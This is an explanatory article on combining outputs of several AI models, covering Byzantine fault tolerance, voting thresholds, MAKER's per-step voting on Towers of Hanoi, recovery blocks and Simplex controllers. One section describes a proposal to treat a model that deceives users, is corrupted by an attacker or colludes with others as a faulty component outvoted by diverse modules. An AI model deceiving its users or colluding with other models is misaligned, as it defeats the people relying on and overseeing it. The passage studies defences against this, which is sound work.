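# Combining the outputs of several AI models, and when a single output is enough

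## Replicas, kinds of failure, and how many replies a caller needs

An AI system can give one task to several models, or to one model several times, and then turn the results into a single output. Developers do this because an answer may be wrong without looking wrong. There are four main ways to choose the output: return what most of the answers agree on, return any answer that passes a trusted check, rely on the best single model, or return an answer only when enough models support it and otherwise leave the task to a person or a fallback. Each depends on assumptions about how the components fail. Computer engineers worked out many of those assumptions decades before language models, when they began building reliable machines from several copies of an unreliable part. They also calculated exactly how many replies are enough.

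In that field, a *replica* is one of several components that receive the same task. The *caller*, or *client*, is the person or program that sends the task and acts on the result.

An incident on an Airbus A321 is a simple case. The aircraft has three sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 left Bilbao for Munich with 109 passengers. Eight minutes after departure, sensor 1 stuck at 4.2°, and a minute later sensor 2 stuck at 4.6°, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*. The third sensor worked, but when its readings came to conflict with the other two, the flight computer disregarded them because it was programmed to treat two similar values as correct, according to the same organisation's *Wikibase Occurrence # 171411*. Using the stuck readings, a function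 that protects the aircraft from too steep an angle of attack pushed the nose down. The *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigators, records that the crew stopped the descent after about a minute, some 4,000 feet lower, and later landed safely.

Three replicas had replied, one reply differed from the other two, and the caller, here the flight computer, used the two that agreed. That rule is correct as long as no more than one sensor is wrong at a time, but on this flight two were wrong. A *failure model* is a stated assumption about how replicas may fail and how many may fail at once. The largest number that may fail at once is the *fault bound*, written f. For the A321's rule, f = 1.

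### Copies, samples and separately trained models

In one sense, a replica of an AI model is an identical copy, with the same learned weights, running on another machine. If the operator also switches off random sampling, working copies should return the same output for the same input. A second copy then protects the caller against a failed machine or corrupted memory, but not against a mistake in what the model has learned, because every copy contains that mistake.

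Repeated samples come from one model that picks each next word at random according to its own probabilities, so a mistake in one sample may be absent from the next. But an error to which the model gives a high probability will still appear in most samples.

An *ensemble* is a set of separately trained models whose outputs a system combines. The models have different weights and often different developers, and they can fail on different inputs. How often they do has to be measured and can't be inferred from their different names.

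### When replicas only crash, any reply will do

Fred Schneider's 1990 tutorial, *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, is still the usual starting point for working out how many replicas and replies are needed. Schneider calls a component faulty once its behaviour no longer fits its specification, and distinguishes two classes of fault. When a *fail-stop* component fails, it enters a state that other components can detect, and then stops. The broader term *crash failure* covers a replica that stops and sends nothing more, whether or not the others can tell. In both cases, everything the replica sent before it stopped was correct. A *Byzantine* component may do anything, including sending wrong answers and colluding with other faulty components.

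If replicas can fail only by stopping, and at most f of them do, then f+1 replicas are enough because at least one survives. The caller can use the first reply from any of them without comparing it with others. For f = 1, the system needs two replicas and the caller needs one reply.

A machine that runs a language model can crash, and a second machine with an identical copy can then reply in its place. A wrong answer is not a crash fault, because the replica did reply. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a proposal for running business tasks by consensus among model-based agents, classes model errors as crash faults, "incorrect but not adversarial", and therefore uses majority votes among 2f+1 agents. If model errors were crash faults, f+1 agents would be enough and no vote would be needed.

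The proposal also points to Paxos and Raft, two protocols that keep replicated records consistent and need 2f+1 nodes to survive f crashes. In a network where a slow node looks the same as a dead one, these protocols must be able to proceed with n−f of their n nodes, and any two groups of that size must share a node so that no decision is lost. This requires 2(n−f) > n, or n > 2f. This argument does not involve outvoting wrong answers. The Byzantine model provides a good reason to use 2f+1 replicas for that purpose.

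### Why voting on outputs takes 2f+1 replicas

If up to f replicas may be faulty and return anything, f or fewer matching replies aren't enough to establish the correct output, because they could all come from faulty replicas that coordinate. But f+1 matching replies from different replicas must include at least one from a correct replica. A correct replica returns only the correct output, so the shared output is correct, and the caller doesn't need to know which replica was correct.

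The caller must also be able to collect f+1 matching replies even when every faulty replica stays silent or sends a different reply. The n−f correct replicas must then supply all f+1, so n−f ≥ f+1, which gives n ≥ 2f+1.

For f = 1, this means three replicas and two matching replies. If the first two replies match, the caller can act without waiting for the third. If they differ, the caller uses the third to break the tie. With only two replicas, the caller could detect a disagreement but not resolve it. If two of the three replicas are faulty and their replies happen to match, the caller gets a wrong answer that satisfies the rule, as the A321's flight computer did.

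Schneider points out that a single voter comparing the replies is itself a component whose failure can ruin the output. The usual remedy is to let the caller count the replies, because a caller that miscounts was already faulty. In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999), the client accepts a result after f+1 replies with valid signatures from different replicas. Where the output drives a physical device, Schneider suggests replicating the device too, for example by giving a wing flap 2f+1 actuators so that it moves wherever the majority push it. A system that uses one further model to merge all its candidate answers has the same weakness as one with a single voter.

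Hardware designers know the case f = 1 as *triple modular redundancy*. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, analysed it for computers in space and military equipment that nobody could repair during operation. Three identical modules feed a voting circuit, which passes on the value that at least two of them give. Let each module work with probability R, independently of the others, and let the voting circuit be perfect. The trio works if all three modules do (probability R³) or if exactly two do (probability 3R²(1−R)), so its reliability is

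3R² − 2R³.

At R = 0.9 this comes to 0.972, and at R = 0.99 the chance of failure drops from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10,000. At R = 0.5 the trio is only as reliable as one module, and below that it is less reliable. Many claims about the accuracy of majority votes rest on the same arithmetic.

Lyons and Vanderkulk's example shows how much depends on where the votes take place. A computer must run for as long as its average time to failure, and has about a 37% chance of doing so. Tripling the whole machine and voting once at the end lowers the chance to about 31%. Dividing the machine into 67 modules, tripling each and voting between them raises it to 95%, even with voting circuits that work only 99.9% of the time. This works because small modules rarely fail, and voting helps most when failures are rare.

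The formula gives a probability and requires failures to be independent, whereas the fault bound gives a non-probabilistic guarantee as long as no more than f replicas are faulty. Schneider notes that designers usually choose f from statistics on component reliability, so justifying the choice tends to require the independence assumption again.

### Why agreeing on an order takes 3f+1

The requests so far have been independent, but many services keep a state that requests change, so the order of requests matters. If a counter stands at 0, "add 5" followed by "set to 10" leaves 10, and the reverse order leaves 15. Two correct replicas that process these requests in different orders will disagree from then on. Schneider's solution is *state machine replication*. Every replica is a deterministic program whose outputs depend only on the sequence of requests, and the system ensures that every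 correct replica processes every request in the same order. The system can skip this ordering for requests whose order makes no difference.

Getting replicas to agree on an order is harder than voting on an output. Correct replicas give the same output for a request because the correct output is determined before any of them replies. No order is correct in advance, so a faulty sender can send conflicting messages to two halves of the replicas and cause correct replicas to disagree.

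Byzantine failures get their name from a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). A commanding general sends an order to the lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's order. This is impossible with three generals if one is a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 reports hearing "retreat". If Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and is lying, Lieutenant 1 must obey the loyal commander and attack. But the commander could instead be the traitor and have sent two different orders. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he must attack in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who hears "retreat" from the commander must retreat. A traitorous commander who sends these two orders can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack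 and the other retreat.

A fourth general solves the problem. The commander sends a value to three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes it on to the other two, and each takes the majority of the three values he has. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant has the true value at least twice, so the majority is correct. If the commander is the traitor and sends three different values, the lieutenants are all loyal and end up with the same three values, so any fixed rule gives them the same result. In general, tolerating m traitors requires at least 3m+1 generals. Lamport later recalled, in a note on *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), that Shostak had found the four-processor algorithm and Pease had generalised it.

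Castro and Liskov derive the minimum of 3f+1 replicas by counting answers. If up to f of n replicas may be faulty, a replica must be able to proceed with n−f answers, including its own, because the other f may never arrive. But the missing answers may be from correct replicas that are slow, so f of the answers it has received may be faulty. The remaining n−2f correct answers must outnumber those f, so n must be greater than 3f. With four replicas and f = 1, a replica receives three answers, at least two of them correct. With three replicas, it would receive only two, and one of them might be faulty.

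Further assumptions can lower the number. If the generals sign their messages and nobody can forge a loyal general's signature, three generals can tolerate one traitor, because a commander who sends two different orders has signed both. Lamport and colleagues extend this to any number of traitors. Their solution also relies on detecting missing messages, which requires known time limits. On a network such as the internet, where messages can be late by any amount, Castro and Liskov use signatures but still need 3f+1 replicas, the minimum for that setting.

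A service needs 3f+1 nodes only to agree on the order of requests. *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services* (Yin, Martin and colleagues, 2003) splits a service into 3f+1 nodes that agree on the order and 2g+1 servers that carry out the requests, where g is the number of faulty servers the design can tolerate. The caller accepts a reply that g+1 servers have certified. Tolerating one fault in each group takes four ordering nodes, which run a generic program, and three execution servers, which do the heavy computation. If a large model does that computation, the design needs three models instead of four. The 3f+1 requirement doesn't apply when a caller sends one self-contained question to several models, because they have no order to agree on. It becomes relevant when agents change something they share, such as a code base or an account.

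### Records that a faulty server cannot forge

Some outputs are *self-verifying*, meaning that they carry proof of their own origin. The standard example is a digitally signed record. Anyone with the right public key can check who signed it, and if a server alters the content, the signature no longer matches. One valid reply is therefore enough to show that the record is authentic, even if every other server is faulty. An output that passes a test the caller trusts is similar, though tests differ in how much they prove.

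A valid signature does not show that a record is the latest one. *Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) gives the example of public-key certificates, which are signed statements that a certain key belongs to a certain user. A faulty server can't change a certificate without detection, but it can ignore an update. If a user revokes a stolen key, the server can keep handing out the old certificate, which will still pass every signature check.

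To find the latest version, a reader has to reach servers that received the last write. Malkhi and Reiter arrange this with *quorums*, sets of servers large enough that any two overlap. A writer sends each update, with a timestamp, to all the servers in one quorum, and a reader questions all the servers in another. What the overlap must contain depends on the data:

- For self-verifying data any two quorums must share at least f+1 servers. At most f of these are faulty, so at least one correct server returns the newest record. The reader throws out everything with an invalid signature and takes the record with the latest timestamp. The timestamp has to be inside the signed part, or a faulty server could make an old record look new.
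- For ordinary data any two quorums must share at least 2f+1 servers. Up to f of them may be faulty, which leaves f+1 correct ones that return the same newest value. The reader needs all f+1, because f servers could have invented a value together.

In a system with four servers (A, B, C and D), quorums of three, and f = 1, a writer updates A, B and C, and a reader then queries B, C and D. B is faulty, C has the new record and D has an old one. If the records are signed, the worst B can do is return an old one, and the reader picks C's because it has a later timestamp. If they are unsigned, B can invent a value with an even later timestamp. The reader then gets three different values and cannot tell which is correct. Adding a fifth server, E, and using quorums of four fixes this. After a write to A, B, C and D, a reader who queries B, C, D and E gets the new value from both C and D, and the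 invented value only from B.

The number of servers needed, n, depends on how many servers any two quorums must share. A quorum can have at most n−f servers, since f may not respond, and two quorums of that size may share as few as n−2f. This overlap must be at least f+1 for signed data, which gives n > 3f, and at least 2f+1 for ordinary data, which gives n > 4f.

A reader of signed data only has to check signatures and compare timestamps, but a reader of ordinary data has to know f in order to demand f+1 equal replies. Malkhi and Reiter also consider readers of ordinary data who do not know the fault bound and simply take the most frequent reply. The correct and current replies must then hold their own against the faulty and the out-of-date ones together, and that takes n ≥ 5f. At f = 1 the thresholds are these:

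| Situation | Replicas needed | With f = 1 | What the caller acts on when f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicas only crash and never send wrong output | f+1 | 2 | any one reply |
| Byzantine failures, vote on outputs | 2f+1 | 3 | 2 matching replies |
| Byzantine failures, replicas must agree on order, no time limits | 3f+1 | 4 | 2 matching replies |
| Stored signed data, quorum reads | 3f+1 | 4 | the latest valid record from 3 servers |
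| Stored ordinary data, quorum reads | 4f+1 | 5 | the latest value that at least 2 of 4 servers return |

### What the thresholds take for granted

The voting thresholds work because correct replicas return the same output. In Schneider's design, they do so because they start in the same state, process the same requests in the same order, and run deterministic programs. Castro and Liskov impose the same requirements. Ordinary software can violate these requirements by accident. For example, Lamport and colleagues mention two processors that read a clock while it is advancing, so one gets the old time and the other gets the new time. Three AI agents that each run their own web search have the same problem. The classical solution is to fetch the input once and give every replica the same copy.

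Random sampling breaks determinism more thoroughly, since replicas that are not faulty may word a correct answer in different ways. The caller can still trust f+1 matching replies, because at least one comes from a correct replica, but such replies are no longer guaranteed to arrive.

By the classical count, 16 replicas can tolerate five faults, but only if they execute the agreement protocol exactly. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) notes that it is unclear how guarantees for deterministic algorithms carry over to language models. It tests groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents built on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The agents read a history of the discussion and wrote proposals with reasons, rather than executing such a protocol exactly. Larger groups reached agreement more slowly and less reliably even when no agent was faulty, and a single Byzantine agent was enough to make consensus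 collapse.

What counts as one replica depends on which failures are shared. Castro and Liskov assume that nodes fail independently. To make this plausible against an attacker, they say, nodes need different implementations of the service and of the operating system, different root passwords, and different administrators. Malkhi and Reiter allow for shared failures by letting a designer list the sets of servers that might fail together, such as all those in one cluster, instead of giving a number f. Their construction then treats each cluster as a single element. By the same reasoning, if a flaw in a model can spoil all its samples at once, five samples from one model and five from another count as two replicas rather than ten.

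The last assumption is that a replica that follows the protocol computes the right function. This is reasonable for a tested program that runs a bank ledger or a file system, but a learned model offers no such assurance. He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, describe model-based validators that follow every rule of the protocol and still approve an invalid action. The theorems still hold if every wrong answer counts as a fault, but then f must be at least the number of models that might be wrong on the same input. Ten identical copies of a model that gets an input wrong will return ten matching wrong replies, enough to satisfy a caller who requires f+1 matching replies for any f up to nine.

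## The case for voting: act on what most replicas say

The case for voting is that replicas that go wrong separately, unlike identical copies, rarely make the same mistake. A wrong answer wins a vote only if several replicas are wrong on the same input and, where many wrong answers are possible, give the same wrong answer. If mistakes are independent, this is much less likely than a single replica being wrong. The caller can then rely on the result without trusting any one replica, knowing which is best, or being able to recognise a correct answer. An operator can also improve accuracy by paying for more votes, even when no better model exists.

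### How accurate a majority is

Suppose a question has two possible answers, an odd number n of voters answer it independently, and each voter is right with probability p. The chance that exactly j voters are right is C(n, j) × pʲ × (1−p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j voters out of n. The majority is right when j is more than half of n, so its accuracy is the sum of these terms from j = (n+1)/2 to n.

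For n = 3 the sum is the formula that Lyons and Vanderkulk used for hardware, and at p = 0.9 it gives 97.2%. With five voters at 90%, all five are right 59.0% of the time, exactly four 32.8% and exactly three 7.3%, so the majority is right 99.1% of the time. Other values of p give very different results:

| Each voter is right | 3 voters | 5 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | over 99.99% |
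| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | about 98% |
| 51% | 51.5% | 51.9% | about 58% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | about 2% |

Adding voters makes the result steadily worse when each voter is right less than half the time, and improves it very slowly when each is right just over half the time.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the general result in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it applies to majority votes between two options and rests on simple premises about the voters' competence and independence. Another survey, also titled *Jury theorems*, separates two conclusions, that larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones and that reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. The calculation above also assumes that all voters are equally accurate. If they aren't, the majority can be less accurate than the best voter.

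When a question has many possible answers, the correct one can win a large vote with less than half the votes, as long as each voter is more likely to pick it than any single wrong answer. Suppose each voter is right 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of six wrong answers, each with probability 10%. In a large group, the correct answer gets about 40% of the votes and easily comes first. But if one wrong answer has a probability of 45%, that answer wins, and adding more votes makes this result more certain.

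Replicas that confer before voting may lose their independence. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a mathematical analysis of groups of agents, excludes debates between language models from its main model because debate messages are persuasive and sometimes confidently wrong.

A vote among n voters doesn't always need n replies. With five voters, three matching votes settle the result. *EMS* (2026), a method for voting among several language models, calls the models one after another and stops once the majority is certain, so the result is always the same as in a full count. If five independent voters are each right 90% of the time on a question with two possible answers, this takes about 3.3 replies on average.

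### From voting circuits to separately written programs

Around 1951 the physicists Keith Brueckner and Murray Gell-Mann tried to show that engineers could make a reliable computer out of very unreliable parts. Gell-Mann recalled on Web of Stories that they assumed each unit worked with a probability only slightly above 50%. They connected majority-voting units more or less at random, hoping to prove that adding units would improve the output exponentially. John von Neumann, a consultant to the project, took up the problem in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952). One of his designs replaced each wire with a bundle of wires and took the value that nearly all of them carried. Lyons and Vanderkulk credit von Neumann with the simpler scheme of three modules and a voter. They also tripled the voter, so that one broken voting circuit would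 not necessarily stop the computer.

Hardware voting protects against parts that wear out or suffer interference, but three computers running the same program share its bugs. In 1977 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed *N-version programming* as a remedy. Several teams independently write a program to the same specification, using different algorithms and programming languages. The specification also defines where the system will compare the programs, what data they must supply there, and how the system will respond if the data differ. A supervising program runs all the versions and, in the simplest case, passes on the most frequent output.

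Chen and Avizienis conjectured that independent work would greatly reduce the chance that two versions would contain the same fault. If so, no single version has to be especially good. In 1984 Avizienis suggested that developers might even combine versions that had not gone through verification and validation testing, lowering costs while raising reliability.

Engineers have since used the method in train switching and airliner flight control. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of the field by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, found clear evidence that the method can be expected to give some increase in reliability over a single version. The size of the increase depends on how often the versions fail together, and in a 1986 experiment John Knight and Nancy Leveson rejected the assumption that they fail independently.

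### Averaging networks and sampling several solutions

Machine learning made different versions much easier to produce, because a developer can train one design several times. Two neural networks with the same architecture end up with different weights if they start from different random values or are trained on different parts of the data. A classifier usually gives a probability for each possible label, so an ensemble can average its members' probabilities for each label and return the label with the highest average.

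Averaging probabilities can give a different answer from a vote. Suppose three networks put the probability that a picture shows a cat, rather than a dog, at 0.90, 0.45 and 0.40. A vote returns "dog" by two to one. The average is 0.58, so the ensemble returns "cat", because the first network's probability is much further from 0.5 than the other two. Letting one network outweigh two others is an advantage only if networks that give high probabilities are usually right.

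For numerical predictions, if the networks' errors average zero, are uncorrelated and all have variance σ², the average of N predictions has an error variance of σ²/N. Averaging ten networks' predictions therefore reduces the typical error by a factor of about three. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the networks share.

A system can't average a language model's written solutions to a problem, but their final answers may be easy to compare. In 2022 Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced *self-consistency*, which randomly samples several solutions from one model, each with its own reasoning, and returns the most common final answer. If five attempts at an arithmetic problem end in 18, 26, 18, 18 and 14, the method returns 18. It works when different lines of reasoning tend to lead to the same correct answer and mistakes lead to scattered wrong ones. Self-consistency improved the scores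 of the language models of the time on reasoning problems, without a second model or further training.

### MAKER: a vote at every step

Self-consistency takes one vote, on the final answers, which helps little with a long task in which every step depends on the one before. A model that makes a mistake on 1% of steps has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps correctly, and about 4 chances in 100,000 of completing 1,000. Hardly any of the final answers to a 1,000-step task would be correct, so the correct ones would not form a majority.

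*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) moves the vote to each step. Its system, MAKER, was tested on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ−1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Leading models in 2025 reliably solved the puzzle with five or six disks, but almost never with many more.

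MAKER divides the task as finely as possible, with one model call for each move. Each call contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but no earlier history. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that does not involve it. The model returns its move and the resulting position, which becomes the input for the next call. Keeping the input short also prevents errors caused by a long record of the model's earlier output.

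For each move, MAKER collects replies until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, a rule Meyerson and colleagues call *first-to-ahead-by-k*. With k = 3, an answer can win 3–0, 4–1, 5–2 and so on. MAKER therefore collects more votes when the replies disagree.

They calculate its accuracy for the worst case, in which all the wrong votes go to the same rival. Take any sequence of votes that the correct answer wins with c+k votes to c. Its probability is pᶜ⁺ᵏ × (1−p)ᶜ. Swap every vote, and the result is a sequence that the wrong answer wins, with probability pᶜ × (1−p)ᶜ⁺ᵏ. The first probability is (p/(1−p))ᵏ times the second, whatever c is. The odds that the winner is correct are therefore (p/(1−p))ᵏ to 1, and the chance that one step goes right is

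pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1−p)ᵏ).

The chance that all s steps go right is this number multiplied by itself s times, or

(1 + ((1−p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

Suppose the model gets 10% of steps wrong, the task has a million steps, and the operator wants a 95% chance of finishing without an error. Each step can then have at most about a 5 in 100 million chance of failing. One vote gives odds of 9 to 1 that the answer is correct, so a lead of k votes gives odds of 9ᵏ to 1. A lead of seven gives about 4.8 million to 1, which leaves only an 81% chance of finishing without an error. A lead of eight gives about 43 million to 1 and a 97.7% chance, so k must be 8.

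When the model is usually right, each step takes about k/(2p−1) votes on average. In this example that is ten votes a step, or ten million calls in total. A task a thousand times as long would need k = 11 and just under 14 votes a step. The required k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, because each extra vote in the lead divides the error rate by nine. The total number of calls therefore grows in proportion to s × ln s, only slightly faster than s itself. The votes on one step can also run in parallel.

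Most of this efficiency comes from the small steps. If one call makes m moves, two replies match only when all m moves match, and the chance of a fully correct reply falls as pᵐ, where p is the chance of getting one move right. At a 10% error rate, the formulas of Meyerson and colleagues imply that making a hundred moves per call would cost about 25,000 times as much as making one. Lyons and Vanderkulk's computer also gained from small modules, but its voting circuits could fail, so reliability was highest when each module was about the size of those circuits. This made the whole machine six times as large. MAKER can vote after every move because comparing two short pieces of text takes almost no computation and hardly ever fails.

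### Why MAKER discards suspect replies

Before counting replies, MAKER discards any that reach 750 tokens (words or parts of words) without finishing or that depart from the required format, and asks again. In tests, replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long reply, the model missed that the smallest disk was on top of another, so it found three legal moves when, according to the instructions, there should have been only one. It then repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

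Long or badly formatted replies are too rare to affect the average error rate much. Meyerson and colleagues discard them mainly because they cause repeated errors on the same steps. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. Both were wrong much more often when the system accepted long replies and repaired bad formatting. Discarding these replies removed some of the shared failures but required a few extra calls.

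For the full run, the researchers chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that answers without extended reasoning. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, made fewer errors per step, but it cost so much more per call that using gpt-4.1-mini and correcting its errors by voting was cheaper. They also ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. At its error rate, the full run needed k = 3.

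With these settings, MAKER solved the 20-disk puzzle in 1,048,575 moves without an error. The number of undecided steps fell exponentially after the third round of votes, so almost all the cost came from the first three rounds. A simpler rule, under which the first answer to get three votes wins, would have given the same result.

One step took 18 votes. Two wrong answers competed with the correct one, and sample replies show that both came from the model mistaking the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. It proposed the same illegal move each time but wrote down different resulting positions, so MAKER counted these as different answers. The correct answer won, and its lead kept growing when the researchers drew more samples afterwards. Still, voting cannot be relied on to remove a shared error like this, and here the votes for it happened to be split.

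### Why the puzzle suited voting

Towers of Hanoi meets the conditions for voting unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Each step was short and had one correct answer, in a fixed format that let a program compare answers exactly. They knew all the correct answers in advance, so they could measure the error rate before choosing k. They used the puzzle to test whether a model could carry out a very long procedure without error, and they acknowledge that an ordinary program can also solve it.

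The calculation also requires the correct answer to be the most likely one on every step, which high average accuracy does not guarantee. Suppose the model is right only 40% of the time on one step and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%. With k = 3 it gets that step right about 23% of the time, and with k = 8 less than 4%. More votes therefore make failure more likely, and one such step among a million is enough to ruin the task. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using different models, or rewording the prompt between votes so that one unlucky wording does not produce the same error each time. Their run did neither and sampled one model repeatedly.

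Many useful tasks do not come already divided into small steps. In a smaller experiment, the researchers had the model divide the work itself, using multiplication of two five-digit or two six-digit numbers. Agents proposed ways to split each problem in two, other agents voted on the proposals, and the system solved and recombined the parts, using further votes as it went. As the number of votes increased, accuracy rose to 100% on the five-digit problems and 95% on the six-digit ones. Multiplication still has an exact answer and well-known ways to divide it up. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether there are important tasks that nobody can divide this way, and they expect steps that call for new ideas to be harder, since correct replies may then differ. Correct free-form answers may also differ, even when the task has only one step.

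### Byzantine fault tolerance as a safety measure

MAKER is designed for accidental errors, but voting might also protect a caller from a model that deceives its users or that an attacker has corrupted. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) proposes treating such a model as a Byzantine component. In this design, 3f+1 AI modules work on every critical decision, where f is the number of faulty modules the system can tolerate. The modules interact only through the voting procedure, and the system can restart or replace a module that the others repeatedly outvote.

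The simplest version compares the modules' answers and takes the majority. For a self-contained question, 2f+1 modules would be enough. For greater assurance, deVadoss and Artzt adapt Castro and Liskov's protocol. One module, the leader, proposes an output, and the system acts on it once 2f+1 modules have accepted it. If they do not accept it, another module takes over as leader. In the original protocol the leader only proposes an order for requests, but here it proposes an answer that may be wrong, so the other modules have to judge it. The result therefore depends on how well they can recognise a bad answer.

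deVadoss and Artzt give the example of a self-driving car with five decision modules. Four identify an object on the road as a plastic bag, one identifies it as a person and votes to brake, and the car drives on. This is the right outcome if the fifth module is faulty, but if it is the only one with a clear view, the vote overrules the one correct warning, much as the A321's flight computer disregarded its one working sensor. deVadoss and Artzt recognise the problem and suggest different thresholds for different actions, such as requiring unanimity for the most sensitive ones. A lower threshold for braking would catch more real dangers but cause more unnecessary stops.

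The proposal depends on the modules failing on different inputs. To make this more likely, deVadoss and Artzt recommend using different architectures, training data, hardware and suppliers, and they cite N-version programming as a precedent. They report no experiments. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) gives some support for mixing models, though on a narrower problem. Replacing an AI judge with a committee of seven different models reduced the success rate of attacks from 73.8% to 19.3%.

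Even so, deVadoss and Artzt state that the guarantee no longer holds if one shared flaw affects more than f modules, and that modules trained towards the same faulty objective could all agree on an unsafe action. They point to the Space Shuttle, whose four main computers ran the same software, so one bug could make them all fail. Its designers added a fifth computer with independently written software as a backup. For AI models, deVadoss and Artzt say that finding a systematic way to produce versions that reliably fail differently is an open research problem.

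## The case for checking: act on one output that passes a trusted test

Suppose a caller asks five models for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633. Four reply that there are none, and the fifth replies 89 and 97. A majority vote would return the wrong answer. But the caller can multiply 89 by 97, get 8,633, and use that reply at once, no matter which model sent it or how many others disagreed.

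The case for checking is that only the *checker*, a procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed output, has to be trusted. The replicas that propose outputs can be unreliable, share flaws or even collude, because a wrong proposal does no harm if the checker rejects it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, applies this to mathematical proofs written by language models, arguing that it doesn't matter if the model hallucinates because the proof checker will reject an invalid proof and the model will have to try again.

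The approach suits tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Factoring is the standard example. As Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains, online encryption depends on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of very large numbers, but anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them.

### Recovery blocks: test, undo, try again

Engineers were combining software versions by means of a test before Chen and Avizienis proposed voting on them. De Florio (2016), in *Application-level Fault-Tolerance Protocols*, traces the method to a 1975 article by Brian Randell, who argued that software needs "redundancy of design" rather than copies of one program. Randell's solution was the *recovery block*, which contains several versions of one part of a program, in order of preference, and an *acceptance test*. It works like this:

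1. The system saves its current state.
2. It runs the preferred version and applies the acceptance test to the result.
3. If the result passes, the system keeps it and never runs the other versions.
4. If the result fails, the system restores the saved state and tries the next version. If no version passes, the block reports a failure to the program that called it, which may have an alternative of its own.

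For a sorting program, the test can check that each item is at least as large as the one before and that the output contains exactly the same items as the input. This test is simpler than sorting and works for any sorting method. The preferred version can use a fast, complicated method, with a slow, simple one as the last resort.

A recovery block normally runs one version, while a voting system usually runs several every time and needs their outputs to match. The versions in a recovery block may give different results as long as each would pass the acceptance test. For this to work, somebody has to write a good test, and the system must be able to undo a failed attempt. An AI agent that has edited files can restore the old ones before another agent tries, but it cannot take back an email it has already sent.

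### Simplex: a simple controller in reserve

Failures in physical systems are also hard to undo, since a computer cannot put an aircraft back where it was a second ago. The *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, therefore tests whether it is still safe to continue and intervenes before a failure occurs.

A Simplex system has a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and decision logic that chooses between them. The complex controller normally runs the machine. The decision logic keeps checking whether the simple controller could still bring the machine to safety from its current position and speed, and switches to the simple controller before that becomes impossible.

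If a drone is descending at 10 metres per second and its simple controller can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 10²/(2×5) = 10 metres to stop. The drone can fall another metre between checks if the decision logic checks its height ten times a second. The simple controller must therefore take over if the drone is less than 11 metres above the ground at any check, and earlier if the complex controller could speed up the descent between checks.

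The complex controller can be a learned model that nobody fully understands. Safety then depends on the simple controller, the decision logic and the sensors they use, which engineers have a much better chance of analysing completely.

### Why two probabilities can be multiplied

*Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) shows how much safer a complex component becomes when a simple second one is added. The paper considers a safety system with two channels, A and B, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. A *demand* is an occasion on which one of them has to do so.

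Channel A is too complex for anyone to claim that it has no faults. It fails on a randomly chosen demand with probability pA. Channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may have no faults. Littlewood and Rushby call it *possibly perfect*, where "perfect" means that it will never fail. The probability that it is imperfect is pB.

If A works on a demand, the system is safe. If A fails and B is perfect, B makes the system safe. The system can therefore fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Even then B might work, since most faults show up only on certain demands, but Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The chance of a system failure is then at most

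P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect).

The last term is pB. The term before it is simply pA, because knowing that B has a fault somewhere doesn't change the chance that A fails on this particular demand. So the system fails on a random demand with probability at most

pA × pB.

If A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the bound is 1 in 100,000. This is an average over systems as well as over demands. Of 100 systems built this way, on average 99 would have a perfect channel B and never fail, and the other would fail on up to 1 demand in 1,000. An operator who buys one system doesn't know which kind it is.

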